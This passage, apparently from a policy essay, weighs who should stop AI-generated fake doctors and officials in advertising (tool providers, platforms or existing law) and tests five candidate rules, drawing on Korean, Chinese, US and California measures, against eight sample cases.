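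Edits after export pose a similar problem for script screening. A provider approves one file, and the customer can then change it with ordinary software or show it in another setting. The fake BBC bulletin caused harm as it spread on WhatsApp without the notice its makers had put on it. Synthesia can require customers by contract to keep a role-play label, but it will usually learn that someone has removed it only when a viewer complains.

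Limits on providers still have some use. The people who make these videos trade ready-made prompts and want results in minutes, so an extra obstacle probably puts some of them off, though nobody has measured how many. However, one skilled person could set up a service that gets around the limits for all the others. Provider rules are likely to work better against sellers who act alone than against a business that supplies them, and any video that gets past the rules still has to reach an audience.

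### The platform that sells the ad

The platform is the last company that can stop the video, and it can do so whichever tool made it. Unlike the tool's provider, it can see the website behind the ad, who is paying, and whether the same "dermatologist" appears in many other ads under different names. It could also ask advertisers for the contact details of any expert who recommends a health product, which the UK advertising code already requires them to hold.

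Platforms have a poor enforcement record. Meta approved the 46,000 deceptive health ads that AI Forensics counted. De Tijd, a Belgian newspaper, searched Meta's public ad library for Dutch-language ads about shares aimed at Belgians during four weeks in July and got 800 results. The Brussels Times' *Fake ads on Facebook reach hundreds of thousands of Belgians* reports that fraudulent financial ads reached that many people in less than a month. Removal often begins with a report from an outsider. *Ultra realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams*, from the consumer group Which?, shows a generated woman in the uniform of Boots, a British pharmacy chain, and the Boots logo changes slightly during the video. Meta removed the videos after Which? sent them in.

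A platform should need less certainty to question an advertiser than to ban one. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other suspected advertisers more. Meta said the documents gave a selective picture. A high threshold is reasonable for a ban, which can ruin an honest business. Even the better screen in the example above is right in only 64% of its flags, but that is enough reason to ask an advertiser for a doctor's name before the ad runs.

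Some of the platforms' newer tools protect only real people. Business AM's *TikTok lance un nouvel outil de détection basé sur l'IA* (2026) describes a system, launched in November, that helps public figures find AI-generated copies of themselves. It doesn't help with Dr L, who is not a copy of a real person.

From 1 January 2027, California will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data in the content they distribute, whether or not it shows a real person. They must show users whether the data exists and which AI system it names, and they may not knowingly strip it out, as far as that is technically feasible. The duty covers only data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. A company's private watermark may not qualify, so it is unclear whether Meta would have had to detect the Google watermark in the antifungal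 ads. A further bill, summarised in the California Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), would extend the ban on stripping data to files that users download from a platform.

The display will probably help investigators more than ordinary viewers, who would have to notice the information and then understand why an AI system's name matters to a doctor's advice. Platforms could also use the data to choose ads for review. An ad with a generated face, a medical title and a link to a supplement shop is a much stronger candidate than one with only one of these features, for the same reason that the narrower screen in the example does better.

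More checking by platforms would also mean more mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that handles disputes over social media decisions, overturned the platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* notes that these include cases the user won because the platform never sent the content, and that the mistakes included removing vital health information. Only people who feel wronged bring such cases, so three-quarters is far above the platforms' overall error rate. Still, a hospital whose accurate video is removed needs someone to answer its appeal, and the platform would have to pay for that as well as for screening.

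## Five possible rules, tested on the same cases

A provider and a platform can each refuse a video with an invented doctor, but they have different information. The provider has the script before anyone is misled, while platforms and courts can look at the product and its audience.

### Who should hold the line

The bluntest call for limits in the tools comes from China. On 2 October 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published *“AI假医生”带货，这病得治*, a commentary on AI-generated doctors who sell medicines. Its writer says anyone can upload a photograph, type a sentence and get a "medical worker" praising a drug within minutes. Many apps advertise one-click generation without restricting requests for a doctor who sells goods, and the writer wants them to restrict such requests. The writer also puts some of the blame on platforms for deleting videos one at a time while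 sellers come back with new faces.

Synthesia has argued since at least 2024 for moderation at the point of creation. Its *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024) warns that without it, people will make harmful videos more easily and spread them at scale. Voica adds, however, that Synthesia can plan for the fairly short list of abuses likely in workplace videos, while safeguards on consumer tools have to cope with "a near-infinite range of contexts". The argument is therefore weaker for a general video generator, whose users might want an AI-generated doctor for almost any reason.

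American federal regulators hold the opposite view. When the FTC set aside its order against the writing tool Rytr, Christopher Mufarrige, who runs its consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". According to Inside Privacy, Ferguson's earlier dissent also argued on free speech grounds that a rule on general-purpose tools regulates "the inputs of speech". Frankfurt Kurnit compares the agency's reasoning to how the law treats pencils, paper and printers. The FTC says it will still pursue people who use AI to deceive.

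South Korea has made advertisers mainly responsible for labelling AI-generated ads, and wants platforms to share that responsibility. PBS's *South Korea to require advertisers to label AI-generated ads* reports that an official promised platform companies would have to make sure advertisers follow the labelling rules.

The pencil comparison is only partly right, because a pencil maker never reads the letter, while a provider may have the script. But the script doesn't tell the provider whether the gel works, who will watch, whether a dermatologist checked the text, or whether the scene comes from a play. A provider that refuses too much also blocks dramatists and teachers, while a platform that reviews ads can wrongly block only advertisers. Whether the provider or the platform should apply the limit therefore depends on which facts the rule requires.

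### Leave it to existing law

1. The law already forbids ads that make people believe in an endorsement nobody gave.
2. The advertiser chose the lie and keeps the money, so the advertiser should answer for it.
3. A special limit on AI would burden honest customers and catch nobody who isn't already breaking the law.

The FTC's endorsement guides already cover invented endorsers, and South Korea used an ordinary law on food advertising against a large seller. NewsTomato's *근절되지 않는 AI 가짜 의사…약사에 애먼 피해 우려* (2026) describes the seller's video, which promised a plastic surgery clinic director's secret to looking ten years younger. A middle-aged man in a white coat recommended the product only to people who wanted a definite change within a month. The man was AI-generated and the product was ordinary food. In June the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety referred the distributor to prosecutors.

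By the time prosecutors acted, the distributor had taken 8.1 billion won (several million US dollars), according to 김 (2026), *"노화 방지 효과 설명하더니, 정체는 AI 가짜의사"…81억 챙긴 업체 '덜미'*. The most serious objection to relying on existing law is that prosecution comes after the sales. Officials also lacked clear grounds for strict action against AI-made ads, Asia Business Daily reported in 2025, even though Korean law already barred doctors from recommending food and cosmetics.

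A defender can reply that amending an unclear statute still leaves the matter to law, and that a provider that knowingly keeps supplying a fraudulent customer may already be liable. That answers the legal difficulty but does little about the delay, because a fine can't undo three months without heart medication, even if it returns the money.

### Allow with a label

1. Viewers are entitled to know that the person speaking to them doesn't exist.
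2. Viewers who know this can decide for themselves how far to trust the figure.
3. A label leaves every honest use in place.

South Korea adopted this rule for recommendations in advertising on 1 June 2026. Kim (2026), in *Don't Be Fooled by AI Doctors... Ads Must Now Label 'Virtual Figures'*, reports that the words "virtual figure" must appear near the figure for as long as it is on screen. Blogs must give the notice in the title or at the start of the post. ChemRadar's *South Korea Amends the Cosmetics Act to Prohibit Misleading Advertisements* (2026) adds that the label's colour must be distinguishable from the background. These requirements address much of the problem of viewers missing small print. According to Segye Ilbo's *‘AI생성 의사’ 표시 없이 쓰면 거짓·과장 광고* (2026), the Korea Fair Trade Commission, which wrote the rule, published draft guidance in October that treats an unlabelled AI recommender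 as false advertising.

The second premise is the weak one. In most experiments, people who noticed and believed a label were influenced nearly as much as before. The words "virtual figure" also don't show whether a real doctor wrote the advice. The Korean columnist Kim Hyung-bae admits that a calm man in a white coat once sold him on a health supplement and that he only later learned the man was AI-generated. He plainly would have liked a label, but the headline of his column, *‘AI 의사’ 표시 의무화, 공염불 될라* (2026), is a warning that compulsory labels may turn out to be empty words.

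Supporters can reply that a label need not be the only safeguard. Under the Korean guidelines, a labelled ad is still unfair if the figure claims experience it never had. A label also need not reduce trust in an honest speaker. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* tested an avatar of a plastic surgeon on 30 of his patients at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. All 30 found it trustworthy, though they had been told beforehand that it was an AI replica. But these patients already knew the surgeon and received $100 each. The result supports the third premise in a clinic, but has little bearing on whether strangers who see a labelled doctor in a feed trust that doctor less.

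### Bar claimed credentials in anything that sells

1. A figure that depicts nobody holds no licence, public office or company post.
2. In an ad, a claim to hold one is there so that buyers will rely on it.
3. The claim is therefore false in a way that matters to buyers, however good the product is.
4. An honest seller can drop the claim and lose nothing true, because an ordinary presenter can read out the same facts.

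South Korea's ban on AI-generated experts in ads for food, drugs and cosmetics began on 27 November. It promulgated the change to its Cosmetics Act on 26 May, six days before the label rule took effect, so legislators hadn't waited to see how well labels worked. The Korea Times' *Korea to ban ads on food, drugs, cosmetics featuring AI-generated experts* (2026) reports that violators face suspension of their business or of their advertising and sales. President Lee Jae-myung repeated the threat the day the ban began and included medical devices (Newspim's *李대통령 "식품·의약품·화장품, AI 가짜 의사 광고 시 영업정지"*, 2026).

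The Cosmetics Act is a good model for drafting such a ban. It covers AI-made voices, images and videos that are hard to tell from real ones and could mislead consumers into believing that a doctor, pharmacist, professor or other expert recommends or uses the product. It doesn't cover obvious cartoons or realistic presenters who claim no expertise. The industry seems able to accept this ban. Economist Korea's *“AI Doctor Ads Banned”...MFDS, Tightens Labeling and Advertising Regulations* quotes an industry official who expects the wider package of amendments to make advertising more credible.

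ETNews' *'AI 가짜 의사' 광고 금지 앞두고…이커머스 셀러 관리 시험대* (2026) describes how online shops do part of the enforcement. Gmarket searches listings for phrases such as "doctor recommended", including words inside pictures, and also checks products listed before the ban. As of 24 November it had found no AI-generated experts. Naver forbids sellers to use virtual people whom shoppers could mistake for experts, but it checks listings only after they go up and asks the seller for an explanation before imposing a penalty. Neither shop controls social media videos that send buyers to a listing that follows the rules. The provider that renders such a video could refuse to make it, which is the best practical argument for applying this rule in the tool as well.

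Critics can fairly say that "claims" and "sells" are both hard to define. A white coat can imply that someone is a doctor without stating it. A hospital's film may bring in paying patients, and a channel like Dr Whitmore's can earn money from views even when the script sells nothing.

The rule can answer the objection about dress by considering what the figure is selling. A white coat beside a supplement suggests that a doctor recommends it, but beside home insurance it may be a joke. The objection about money is harder to answer. A provider could apply the rule only where the script or the customer's order shows that the video promotes something, which would also avoid most of the false alarms from screening every video that shows a doctor. But this would leave channels that earn their money from views to the platform that pays them, which is a significant concession.

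### Require a named professional's approval

1. Patients rely on a doctor because someone with training has formed the opinion and can lose her licence over it.
2. A generated face misleads them about this when no such person exists, and needn't when one does.
3. A figure may therefore claim credentials only if a real person who holds them has approved the script, and the video names her.

Baydili and colleagues support the idea behind this rule, concluding that healthcare institutions should verify professional identity as well as moderate content. The Mayo Clinic pilot gives an idea of what full approval involves. Patients asked their questions aloud, and the software matched each one to a recorded answer on one of ten topics. The surgical team had validated all the answers. The software answered 297 of 300 questions. Patients complained mainly that the range of answers was too narrow,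 which is a consequence of having surgeons approve each one.

Sellers could hire a doctor to approve their scripts, and some real doctors will approve nonsense. If checking a script takes ten minutes and a physician charges $300 an hour, approving one hospital film would cost $50. Approving 200 different ads, about as many as the antifungal seller was running, would cost $10,000, which a profitable seller would readily pay.

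The better argument for the rule is that it gives people a named doctor, whom a patient can look up, a journalist can call and a licensing board can discipline. They can't do any of this with Dr L. The rule makes bad advice traceable, and it may deter doctors who would sign anything as long as nobody found out. It can't override stricter laws, though, such as the EU's bans on professional recommendations.

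### Judge by the harm the claim could do

1. What matters is what happens to people who believe the video.
2. That depends more on the claim than on the speaker, since advice to stop taking statins is dangerous from a doctor or a neighbour.
3. Every limit burdens honest customers, so the strict ones belong where a mistaken belief would do most damage.

Synthesia's medical rules, which Diaz-Gomes sets out, already work partly this way. For example, a reviewer can enforce the ban on promoting prescription drugs without asking who the speaker is supposed to be.

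The Korean anti-ageing food is a problem for this rule. If the food was harmless and the average buyer spent 100,000 won, about 81,000 people each lost a modest sum. A reviewer who considered only the possible harm to each buyer would have approved the video. The rule would also allow an invented dermatologist to read an accurate script.

A rule could instead be based on the total loss across all viewers, but that depends on how many people see the ad, which the provider doesn't know when it renders the video. A workable version would sort videos by subject (health, money, law, government) rather than forecast damage. This would be more useful for deciding how closely to check a video than for deciding whether to allow it.

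### The eight cases

The table applies each rule separately. "Credentials" include public offices and company posts as well as licences. The existing-law column follows American law except where it mentions Europe. The hospital's film accurately explains how to take a medicine, the trailer shows a generated surgeon at work, and the parody is an unlabelled announcement by an absurd police chief.

| Case | Existing law | Label | No claimed credentials | Named approver | Possible harm |
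|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement ad, unnamed figure in a white coat | Unlawful if viewers think a doctor recommends it | Allow with label | Refuse if the coat counts as a claim | Refuse | Depends on the health claim |
| Hospital's labelled explainer | Lawful | Allow | Allow, nothing is for sale | Allow once it names the clinician | Allow after a careful check |
| Bank's training film, invented chief | Lawful | Allow with label | Allow, nothing is for sale | Refuse, unless fiction is exempt | Allow |
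| Start-up's investor video, invented chief | Unlawful if it misleads investors | Allow with label | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Tax service's ad, generated official | Unlawful | Allow with label | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Drama trailer | Lawful | Label, unless fiction is exempt | Refuse on a literal reading | Refuse, unless fiction is exempt | Allow |
| Doctor's approved avatar of herself | Lawful if honest, but not for medicines or foods in the EU | Allow with label | Allow, the licence is hers | Allow | Depends on the advice |
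| Parody | Lawful | Label, which may ruin it | Allow if it sells nothing | Refuse, unless fiction is exempt | Allow |

A label doesn't fix the investor video or the tax ad. An investor who reads "virtual figure" may still believe that a man of that name runs the company and uses an avatar to save time. The video fails because it misleads investors about who controls the money, which the label doesn't tell them. The tax ad fails because it misleads viewers about whether the state backs the service. Approval wouldn't make the ad acceptable either, because American ethics rules forbid federal employees to use their office to endorse a private business.

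The supplement ad is by far the most common of the eight cases in real life, and the rules differ most on it. Nobody in it says "doctor", so under the FTC's approach a lawyer has to establish what viewers inferred from the figure's coat. A ban on claimed credentials would cover the ad more directly if it treated clothing as a claim. The Korean wording covers it without mentioning clothing, because it applies if consumers could believe that an expert recommends the product. The harm rule would allow the figure to wear the coat while promising that magnesium "supports sleep".

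The hospital's film passes the credentials rule only because it sells nothing. If it included a link for booking a knee operation, it would be an ad with an invented clinician and would fail. Requiring a named approver works better here because the hospital has plenty of clinicians to name. Under the harm rule, an accurate film about blood thinners would, oddly, get a closer check than a vitamin ad, because a mistake about the dose could kill someone. That is sensible as a check on accuracy, but it doesn't address whether anyone is posing as a doctor.

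If a provider refuses every generated face with "Dr" in the script, it wrongly refuses a doctor's avatar of herself, although the licence and the opinion are both hers. Her video is acceptable because she exists and has approved the words, and both facts lie outside the video. A ban on claimed credentials therefore needs the approval rule as an exception.

Applied literally, the credentials rule prohibits the trailer, because the film is for sale and the character claims to be a surgeon. But she makes that claim to the other characters. New York's exemption for expressive works gives the right result because it depends on the product being advertised. A credentials rule could give the same result if it covered only figures who speak to the audience as professionals.

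The approval rule fits fiction badly, as the bank's film and the parody show. When the invented chief orders an improper transfer so that trainees can practise refusing, no real banker would adopt the order as advice, though somebody at the bank will have commissioned the scene. The bank can explain this to its provider because it has a contract and a contact there. The parodist may have only a cheap account and a script that looks like impersonation. Of the eight customers, the parodist is the one whose purpose a provider is least able to judge, and the provider would not need to judge it under a limit that applies only to videos that sell something.
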